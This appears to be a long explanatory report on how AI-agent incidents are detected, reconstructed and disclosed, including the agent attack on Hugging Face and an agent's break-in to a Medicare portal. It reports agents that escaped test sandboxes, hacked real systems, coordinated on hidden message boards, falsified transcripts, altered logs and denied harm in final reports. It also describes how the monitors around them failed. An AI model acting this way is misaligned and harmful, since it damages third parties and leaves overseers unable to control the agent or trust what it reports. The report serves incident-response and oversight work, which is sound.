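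The criticism of the list is accurate, as National Law Review's summary gives the same four layers. The agencies do address identity, however. They recommend giving agents only the access they need, and include credential management among established good practice. TechRadar itself notes that, under Practice 6.4, developers should revoke credentials they control, and ExecutiveGov reports that the document refers to a separate government report on protecting identity tokens.

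A further defence is that NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the document mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, although they say it may also apply to companies deploying such agents. CISA's description, quoted by The Vanguard USA, emphasises unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. An agent in a working sandbox has few accounts to monitor, and a gateway can record all its traffic. A company whose agents handle email and payments depends far more on identity logs.

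But the July incident was well within that scope, and identity records mattered there too. Agents had created two administrator accounts on OpenAI's package server by 27 June, and unusual calls to identity services triggered the 19 July alert. Even a laboratory should therefore treat identity as a fifth layer. It would still need the other four, because the second message board worked through requests that required no login.

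### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

After July 2026, OpenAI set a goal of notification within 30 minutes. It also required staff to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a paged alert was false.

Under the new rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. The rule still depends on what "false" means. The agents were probing the network that day, but someone who considered this normal in a hacking test might still have called the alert false. It would be safer to count an alert as false only if the activity did not happen or if someone had authorised it beforehand.

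If the rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI would have had to pause by about 12:33. Agents stole the secrets from its research network more than two hours later. The pause could have prevented the theft, but only if the alert had paged someone and the pause had covered the agents responsible.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had an incident during a test in 2026 and reportedly contained it within an hour. An hour leaves little time to pass a warning between departments, so the people who saw the warning probably had direct contact with someone who could stop the test. At OpenAI in June, by contrast, an accurate diagnosis did not lead to a stop.

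Thirty minutes is still too long for some agents. The refund incident lasted 14 minutes from first refund to last, so it would have ended before the deadline. A sub-agent with a longer-lasting token could have issued 600 refunds in that time. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agents may fail faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk. The Key Practices call for software to shut down affected runs automatically and pause similar agents.

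### Can an agent repair its own incident?

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) automate the repair as well as the stop, using a system that works inside the agent's loop. A developer writes rules with three parts: the tool that triggers the rule, a plain-language description of the incident, and instructions for repairing it. One example rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code. If a copy of a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder, the agent must delete it and check for others.

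After each tool call, the agent checks its surroundings and recent steps against the relevant rules. If it finds an incident, it carries out the repair and abandons the original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar future plans, a step Xiao and colleagues call eradication.

They tested the system on three types of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one handled objects in a simulated physical environment, and one used a web browser. The table shows the combined results for all three by category.

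| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 that could be repaired |
| Simulated physical tasks | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 of 143 (94%) |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 of the 44 detected (98%) |

The system's detection and repair together took an average of 17 to 38 seconds, depending on the type of agent. When the researchers removed the written repair instructions and let the agents work out their own repairs, success rates fell substantially.

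The perfect repair score for code excludes 445 code incidents, 78% of the total. Xiao and colleagues treated repair as not applicable to these because the harm was irreversible. An agent cannot undo reading a sensitive file or reliably recall one it has posted online.

The detection figures come from favourable conditions, because the researchers wrote the rules from the same risk categories they used in the tests. GPT-5 could write usable rules itself, but detection in code tasks fell to about 85%, and some of its proposed repairs were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file. Probably nobody would have written a rule about agents leaving each other messages on a package server before seeing it happen.

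In one of the weaker results, the system detected 19 of 30 incidents in which the agent was supposed to write code with a missing default case. Xiao and colleagues explain that the agent often did not produce the fault, but by their own definition, the 30 should include only tasks in which an incident occurred.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain. There were no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but that is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. The browser agent also failed to complete 27 of its 35 safe tasks, so it may not have reached some steps that could have set off an alarm. Checking the rules made safe tasks take at least 40% longer.

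A more basic difficulty is that the agent judges and repairs its own conduct. In the code tests, the agent followed risky instructions from the researchers. These would not be control incidents under the Key Practices' definition, because somebody had instructed the action. The study therefore provides little evidence about an agent that exceeds its task on its own initiative, and even less about one that tries to hide it, as some of OpenAI's agents did when they tried to alter their message logs. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on how well the agent reasons. They suggest referring cases to a person when the agent reports low confidence, but an agent that is deceptive or confidently wrong would not trigger a referral.

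Repair can also destroy evidence. If the agent deletes the exposed file immediately, investigators may lose its contents, its permissions and the time the agent created it. It would be safer for the harness to pause the agent and copy its state, then ask a model from a different family to check for an incident. The agent could still propose a repair, but a person or a separate program should carry it out.

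## How complete are reconstructions in practice?

Few companies will have as much evidence about an agent incident as investigators had about the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face obtained some of the attacking agents' logs, and outside researchers had more than a thousand transcripts that included the agents' reasoning text. Both still had gaps in their evidence, and only the researchers could estimate how much they were missing.

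### What Hugging Face recovered

On 27 July 2026, Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary at length. The company recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

Much of the evidence came from a third party's machine, a code sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting. The agents had taken over the sandbox and ran the campaign from it. While Hugging Face was stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox. These recorded the agents' commands, but the agents had split up and encrypted many of the programs they sent. Hugging Face used an AI model to decipher most of this material, then matched the commands with its own platform logs. For example,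 a command that uploaded a malicious dataset should match an upload in the platform's log and a job on one of the machines that process datasets.

The sandbox logs showed that the agents had issued the commands, even those that used stolen credentials, but could not always show what effect the commands had on Hugging Face. The platform logs provided some of that missing information.

The figure of 17,600 is a lower bound, as long as investigators did not attribute anyone else's actions to the agents. Hugging Face retrieved only some of the logs and could not decipher everything in them. It would also have missed actions that agents took from other machines, unless these left recognisable traces on its platform. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face wrote of "tens of thousands of automated actions", although its log contained just over 17,000 events. The summary gives no estimate of how many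 actions are missing, which would be hard to produce without an independent list of what the agents did.

The daily totals come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
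| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

About 28% of the actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The company's own logs would have shown little of this preparation. The low total for 10 July may mean that the agents ran fewer commands that day or that Hugging Face recovered fewer of the logs, and it's impossible to tell which from the count alone.

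The preparation also makes it harder to say how long the attack lasted. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording about the duration. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside the company's production systems only from 11 to 13 July.

### Matching messages with transcripts

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts.

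The copy of the board contained about 1.2 million entries but far fewer messages, because an agent had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of entries to share it. The researchers' software put most of these entries back together and identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

On their first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much of the activity this set covered, they took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and looked in the set for the agents that wrote them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

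For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. Some of these 1,196 transcripts were already in the earlier set. The fuller set added detail and also changed the researchers' understanding of the incident. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a stage of a project, but learned that it was the name of an agent that coordinated hundreds of others.

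They then repeated the test with 100 messages drawn at random from the board, excluding files. An AI agent searched every transcript for the tool call that had written each message. It found the exact call for 93 messages. For six more, it found the agent that was probably responsible but not the call, and for one it found neither.

Some of the six messages were posted after the agent's transcript ended. Others were posted just before a container reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript. The messages stayed on the board, and one agent wrote in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it did not remember sending.

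Wijk and colleagues concluded from these results that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. By a standard calculation, 93 matches in a sample of 100 are consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate suggested that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. That fits these results, but outsiders can't check the estimate because OpenAI redacted part of the method.

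The 90% also applies only to the main board. The transcripts were included because they mentioned the board, and the test messages came from it, so both would miss an agent that joined the attack without using the board. The researchers found agents sharing files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face, though their searches suggested that this was a small minority of the communication.

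Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test, but they acknowledge that a more ambitious falsification might have left no trace.

### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers that it could not reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available.

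The researchers worked them out from moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date or by receiving a dated reply from a website. They spaced the steps between two such moments evenly:

`t = t1 + (t2 − t1) × k / n`

Here `t1` and `t2` are the two known times, `n` is the number of steps from `t1` to `t2`, and `k` is the number of steps the agent had taken since `t1`. Suppose an agent saw that it was 10:00 and, 40 steps later, that it was 10:20. The formula puts the tenth step at 10:05. But if the first step was a command that took 15 minutes, the tenth step happened at about 10:16.

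To measure such errors, the researchers hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The trials were biased in the method's favour, because known times tend to occur close together and the test needed one on each side of the hidden time. Estimates near the start or end of a run, or in a long stretch without a known time, are less reliable.

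OpenAI then retrieved the exact times of 20 actions as an independent check. The agent had seen the time at ten of these actions, and the researchers' readings for them were correct to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between known times, and the researchers' estimates were correct to within a few minutes. Only these estimates tested the formula, and ten are too few to reveal a rare but large error.

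The rebuilt times are accurate enough to chart activity by the hour. They are not accurate enough to show which of two agents acted first when their actions were a minute apart, unless one agent had read what the other wrote.

### The week before the copy

Agents could have edited or deleted messages on the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory by 13 July. By 19 July, they also had administrator rights on the servers that ran it.

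Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for attempts to do this. They found several, but none that succeeded, and think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way. But their transcripts ended on 13 July, so they could not check the days when the agents had the most power over the server.

The completeness test would also have missed deletions. The 100 sample messages came from the copy, so they could not include any that agents had already deleted. Even if agents had deleted 10,000 messages, the researchers might still have matched 93% of the sample.

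The reverse check, searching the board for messages that the transcripts show agents writing, could reveal deletions. The researchers had most of the material for this, including a list of about 110,000 messages compiled from the transcripts. The board held about 70,000 messages and files. They attribute most of the difference to failed posts and some of it to duplicates. Deletions would also widen the gap, so the totals can't rule them out. A hash of the board's contents, stored on another system before 13 July, would have shown whether anyone had later changed the messages it covered.

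### When AI reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

Both groups of investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents. Hugging Face used them to build its timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It reports finishing in hours work that would usually take days. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models in six days, and OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

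Both groups also ran into safety filters at first. When Hugging Face sent real attack commands to commercial models, the providers' filters, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in its logs inside the company. OpenAI turned the filters off for the researchers. A company that might need to investigate an attack should have a suitable model tested and ready beforehand.

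The AI agents made mistakes that took the researchers some time to notice. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings.

The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, which it described as a harmless diagnostic. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too critical, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

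The researchers did most of this analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They did not catch it lying but are not confident that they would have, and reading about agents cooperating against their operator might have encouraged it to do the same. A model from a different family would have reduced this risk, though it could still have made the other mistakes.

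Some of the investigation's main findings depend on the AI's judgement. The estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack comes from an automated search of the transcripts, as does much of the evidence that they were mainly interested in the scorer. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted the test's solutions, which was reasonable because the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to such tests. An AI agent reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

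Results like these also depend on how the question is worded. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at about 50%.

Several checks can make AI analysis more reliable:

- **Test it on known cases.** The search for falsified transcripts missed one that the researchers had found by other means. If a search finds 40 of 50 known cases, it probably misses many unknown ones too.
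- **Have people read the results when there are few enough.** A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.
- **Require a reference to the exact line.** A person can then open the transcript without first reading pages of summary.
- **Use ordinary software for anything it can decide.** A program can count messages or compare files without having to interpret them.

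### Testing causes by replication

An investigator with the operator's records can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the agent again. Researchers can apply a similar test to a public report without those records. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, which turns public reports of agent incidents into experiments. It treats each report as a claim that an agent with a given task encountered a given hazard and took an action that caused harm.

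In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database even though the customer had ordered a freeze on changes. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. ROGUE-AI built two offline versions of this situation. In the incident version, running the software's ordinary tests wipes the live records. The control version is identical except that the tests use a temporary database. Agents wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

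The effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities:

`effect = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)`

This comparison is valid only if the hazard is the only difference between the two versions, and the harm is possible with it and impossible without it. The replication also has to stay close to the report. If its builder added a deadline or a hint that the original agent never had, the replication would test a different claim.

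AI agents find the reports, compare them with the best available source and build the replications, at an average cost of $3.28 each. To limit the agents' mistakes, a model from another vendor reviews each build, and ordinary software checks the final files, payments or messages to determine whether harm occurred.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Incidents collected | 253 |
| Verified | 244 |
| Eligible for replication | 199 |
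| Replications built | 108, covering 96 incidents |
| Reproduced in the main tests | 57 of 108 |
| Reproduced after further attempts | 96 of 108 (89%) |

Incident reports can be unreliable. At the checking stage, Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 records, usually because a number, a date or a model's name was wrong. Sources contradicted two others. In one, a headline attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed it to human error. An incident was eligible only if an action the agent chose had caused the harm and if replicating it did not require training a model.

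The 89% figure counts a replication as reproduced if harm occurs in even one incident session. In the main tests, five current models each tried every version three times. They caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control sessions. For 32 of the 108 replications, the difference between incident and control sessions was unlikely to be due to chance.

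Of the 39 that reproduced later, 23 did so only with older or weaker models. This may be only a minor weakness for older incidents, since the original agents probably ran on older models too. The other 16 reproduced after the system changed the replication, for example by allowing the agent more steps or restoring a product detail that the report had left out.

A successful replication shows that the hazard can cause the harm in agents built on the models tested. Like any re-run, though, it can't prove what caused the original incident. Replit's agent might have deleted the database for a different reason, and another hazard might produce the same result. The outcome also depends on how the builder fills the gaps in a report. When a different AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, the two versions agreed in only six cases on whether the incident recurred.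 Each version had only three incident sessions, so chance could explain some of the disagreement.

ROGUE-AI replicated only one step of the Hugging Face incident, the agents' decision to communicate. Seventy agents received tasks on an isolated network, and half of them lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without keys posted requests there, the first after about a minute. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 posted, although the board was still running.

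The replication is good evidence that agents will use an unassigned channel if they know about it. But in July, an agent had to create the main board itself, which is a bigger step than using one listed in a configuration file. The replication used Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from a different company, so it can't show why OpenAI's persistent research model behaved as it did. It also did not attempt the sandbox escape.

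A report can be accurate even if attempts to replicate the incident fail. Of the 12 cases that Wang and colleagues never reproduced, seven concerned deletions or cloud systems, and their reports described the harmful command but little of what led up to it. In three others, from tests of AI models, nothing in the task gave the agent a reason to take the harmful step. The remaining two involved malicious instructions, including the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, and the last model they tried identified the instructions as attacks and refused to follow them.

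Even with a full record and as many re-runs as they wanted, the researchers could not always find a cause. They took 208 sessions in which an agent had caused harm and re-ran the same model at the first harmful step with one thing changed, such as removing the task's request for that step or adding a warning about the hazard. At least one change cut the rate of harm by half or more in 118 sessions (57%), and in 62 of those, two or more changes each did. In 42 other sessions, the model kept taking the harmful step even when a warning appeared immediately before it.

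Investigators who have only a public report are much worse off, because such reports rarely include the model's version, its standing instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool result just before the harm. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for these records. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the five models tested, omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of the 136 sessions where it had caused any.

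## What must organisations tell one another and the authorities?

Outside researchers could read the transcripts of the July attack because OpenAI gave them access. Most organisations harmed by someone else's agent depend on what its operator chooses to tell them. The operator often can't know what its agent did to another organisation's system without asking that organisation.

### Who holds which record

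On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which several parties each held part of the evidence. According to Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests in an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines online.

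In one test, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the Python Package Index, a public library of software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs packages to check them for malware.

Anthropic could read the model's reasoning, which showed that the model thought the scanners were scripted actors in the test. Irregular ran the machines, so it was well placed to provide network records. The package library would have had the account and download records, and only the owners of the 15 systems could examine what the package had done to those systems.

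In another incident, a fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The model attacked the real company, extracted credentials and reached a database. This was an incident because a real company owned the website, but that fact lay outside the test, so a transcript of the run could look like an attack on the assigned target.

The division is similar when a vendor hosts an agent that logs in through an outside platform and then damages a third organisation's system:

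| Party | What it usually holds | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The transcript, the model version and the record of any stop | Whether the agent's requests succeeded, and what they changed |
| Victim | The log of the system the agent acted on | When the agent was active, what it sent, what it left behind and whether it has stopped |
| Platform | The record of accounts, tokens and logins | Which credentials the agent misused, so that it can revoke them |

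The victim can start searching on the first day without the whole transcript if it has a time window in UTC, the network addresses the agent used, the requests it sent and a list of any files or accounts it created. The victim can then send back the matching log entries, which may show that a request succeeded when the vendor thought it had failed.

Vendors can easily forget to notify a platform where credentials were compromised, because the platform itself may have suffered no visible damage. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that credentials on four other platforms had also been compromised, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If nobody tells a platform, neither it nor the credentials' owners have a reason to cancel them.

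Telling others can also uncover other incidents. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July and found the three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack uncovered an intrusion in Australia.

### The Medicare case

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get non-public data from another government body, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal.

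Documents the government released in November show how long the news took to travel. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion | 54 |
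| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia found the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office heard | 92 |
| 24 September | The government told the public | 97 |

The usual figure for OpenAI's delay, which TechRadar also gives, is 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. That count mixes two time zones. The intrusion happened on 18 June in UTC and 19 June in Canberra, and the email arrived on 9 September in UTC and 10 September in Canberra. Counting in either zone alone gives 83 days. The extra day matters little here, but the same mistake in a log search would send an investigator to the wrong day.

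OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the intrusion and at least 29 more to report it. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since OpenAI says its review covered billions of runs. But it could have sent a provisional warning first and corrected it later.

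The email went to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. TechRadar advises companies to make sure AI developers can find the right contact, and to put notification terms in their contracts with agent vendors. Such terms would not have helped here if Services Australia was not the vendor's customer. Developers therefore need a way to urgently reach organisations that are not their customers, for example through a national cyber agency.

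The message did contain useful information. OpenAI explained that the agent had used the server's public interface to run instructions on it without an account or password. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed personal information or credentials, and offered supporting evidence.

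The agent had used no account, so Services Australia could not have found it through identity records. The portal's log was the obvious place to check OpenAI's description, but TechRadar warns that organisations typically keep such logs for 90 days. If the portal's log was kept that long, the entries for 19 June would have expired on 17 September, a week after the email arrived and two days after Services Australia confirmed the flaw.

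The victim had a chance to notice the intrusion on its own. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the portal had blocked the agent before it found a way round. He also said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A series of refused requests followed by a successful one might have been a useful alarm if the portal logged them.

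### What public disclosures leave out

Delays of this length are common among the incidents that become public. In IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the security company Manifold Security gives a median of 70 days between an agent's first harmful action and a company's disclosure of it. As of 30 October, Manifold had counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator did not intend.

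The 70 days are counted from the agent's action, so they include any time before the company knew about it. Two companies with the same delay may therefore have different faults. One may have discovered the incident on day 69 and published immediately, while the other may have known about it for more than two months without publishing.

The list also leaves out undisclosed incidents. An incident on 1 September could appear in a count made on 30 October only if the company disclosed it within 59 days. Slower disclosures of recent incidents are missing, so the final median for this period may be longer. On the other hand, several developers began searching their old records in the summer of 2026, and such searches turn up incidents with long delays. The median therefore describes this list better than it describes companies in general.

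Only 24% of the incidents, or about 14, had a fully disclosed root cause. Some companies may have withheld a cause they knew, while others may never have found it, and the 24% figure does not distinguish between them. Companies gave the exact model and version in 12% of the incidents, or about seven. Without the version, nobody outside the company can re-run the incident on the same model, and customers cannot tell whether they are using that model.

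Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years". He also accepted that a company may need time to fix a weakness before describing it in public. This is a good reason to delay a public report but not a private warning to the victim, who may be the only one who can fix the weakness. Jack Nelson, security chief of the software company Ivanti, likewise suggests that companies may often need to contact users before going public.

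Nelson recommends the CVE catalogue of software flaws as an imperfect model. A CVE entry identifies a particular weakness in a product so that users can install a fix. Such entries would suit the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in the package server, but would have been less helpful for the agents' first message board, which worked because they had permission to write files.

### What a report should contain

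Pustozerova and colleagues propose 17 fields for reporting security incidents that involve agents, based on input from 23 experts. They intend the fields mainly for attacks on agents, but note that the same fields could also describe incidents that agents cause.

| Part of the report | Fields |
|---|---|
| The agent and its actions | Messages between agent and user; reasoning text; origin and version of outside data; data read and written; autonomy allowed by design; autonomy actually exercised |
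| Its capabilities | Trust boundaries; tools available; tools used, with arguments and responses; actions on the operating system; agent identity; delegation chain; authentication tokens |
| Its components | Planned arrangement of agents; agents actually involved; coordination protocols; messages between agents |

Several fields in the report come in pairs, one for the intended design and one for what actually happened. Suppose the company with the missing orders table required a person to approve every deletion, but its clean-up script had no approval step. The report would list the approval requirement under the agent's intended autonomy and the missing approval under the autonomy it exercised. A reader could then see that the fault lay partly in the safeguard.

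The list has no field for a stop order or for revoked credentials. In the refund example, a company could complete all 17 fields without mentioning that an engineer stopped the parent agent at 10:10 and left its sub-agent running. The list also has no field for the receiving system's log, so a complete report might contain every argument the agent sent to the payment system without letting a reader check which refunds the system had paid.

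The reports would be much easier to link to other evidence if they also included the identifiers of the run and its credentials, matching entry numbers from the receiving system, the time and scope of each stop, and the time zone and known error of each clock. None of these would take much space.

A working token in a report could let any reader repeat the intrusion, so the field for authentication tokens should contain only an identifier or a hash.

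### How to share evidence safely

Companies should record more than they disclose. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence an investigator needs to reconstruct an incident from the part that belongs in a report, and suggest different levels of detail for public release, reproducing the incident and use in court. In the Medicare case, Services Australia needed the exact requests to find them in its log. The public needed to know what the agent had reached, but publishing working requests before the agency fixed the portal would have let others send them too.

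Two companies can also find out, without exchanging their logs, whether they are investigating the same incident. Each lists identifiers, such as hostnames, token numbers and storage accounts, and hashes every item with a shared secret key. A third party, such as a national cyber agency, compares the hashed lists and reports only the matches. It does not have the key, so it cannot work out the identifiers, and neither company sees the other's list.

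If the hashes did not use a secret key, anyone who received a list could recover the internet addresses in it by hashing guesses. IPv4 addresses, the older and still common type, have only about 4.3 billion possible values, which one graphics card could hash in seconds. On 17 July, comparing lists hashed with the same secret key might have shown OpenAI and Hugging Face that they were investigating the same incident.

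Public reports are safer if they use fixed categories instead of free text, which can accidentally reveal names and business details. Each category has to be broad enough to fit several incidents. A report that an agent at a hospital in a small country deleted radiology records in May may identify the hospital without naming it. But other hospitals would learn very little from a category as broad as "agent damaged data".

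Incident reports can expose confidential information even when a regulator publishes only totals. If a competitor submitted all but one of the incidents in a category, it could subtract its own reports from the monthly count and learn about the remaining company. Pustozerova and colleagues warn of this kind of attack, and of another in which someone deliberately causes a reportable incident to force the victim to disclose confidential information.

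They also warn that an agent used to write reports could be manipulated into leaking or hiding information. Companies already use AI for this work. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian Australia report that OpenAI used AI to help write its email about the Medicare portal. A person should at least compare the draft with the evidence before sending it.

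### What the law requires

The main duties in the European Union, California and New York differ in what triggers them and how quickly a company must act.

| Rule | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Log events throughout a high-risk system's life, and keep the logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Make it possible for the people overseeing a high-risk system to stop it | The same dates |
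| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the gravest cases | 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53, as signed in 2025 | Report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

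Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Pustozerova and colleagues report that the Omnibus did not postpone Article 73. The duty to report therefore starts before the duty to keep the logs that would support a report. It is also unclear how much Article 73 can cover in the meantime, because the rules on which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed chapter.

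Many business agents will probably fall outside these rules. An agent that issues refunds, for example, is not obviously high-risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice gives more detail. According to the code, companies cannot reconstruct everything after an incident, so they have to decide beforehand what to collect.

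Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities of a serious incident before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the model to see whether the fault disappears would clearly count. The wording concerns investigations, so it does not seem to forbid an emergency stop. Copying the agent's state before changing anything would make it much easier for a company to comply.

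The EU's reporting duty depends on harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that breaks into a system without causing such harm may not trigger it. The California and New York laws also focus on severe harm and catastrophic risk. The Medicare intrusion probably would not have been reportable under any of these laws, because the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal files but apparently no patient records.

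Even if the intrusion had qualified, a deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email, and a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI's team documented the intrusion, though better monitoring could have. Infosecurity Magazine contrasts this with an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which contained an agent within an hour after its monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

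A report to a state authority may also do little for the victim unless the authority passes the warning on. A company could meet its legal deadline while the organisation it harmed still knows nothing. The US agencies' voluntary Key Practices are better in this respect because, according to TechRadar, developers following them should notify affected organisations directly.

### Do the rules require records that join?

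None of these laws requires a company to link its logs, its identity records and its record of stopping the system. The EU's logging rules omit delegation, and Pustozerova and colleagues point out that they also prescribe no fields for tool calls or changes to an agent's memory. Article 14 requires a way to stop the system, but the log of the stop need not share an identifier with the agent's transcript. California and New York mainly require reports to give the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short, plain description.

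The company in the refund example could therefore keep its logs for six months, have a working kill switch and file its report on time, and still lack the records to prove who authorised the agent to make the refunds.

The legal minimum of six months for keeping records may also be too short. Pustozerova and colleagues describe attackers who compromise an agent in small steps, for instance by adding a few misleading notes to its memory over a long period. By the time anyone recognises the pattern, a company that kept records only for the legal minimum may have deleted those of the first steps.

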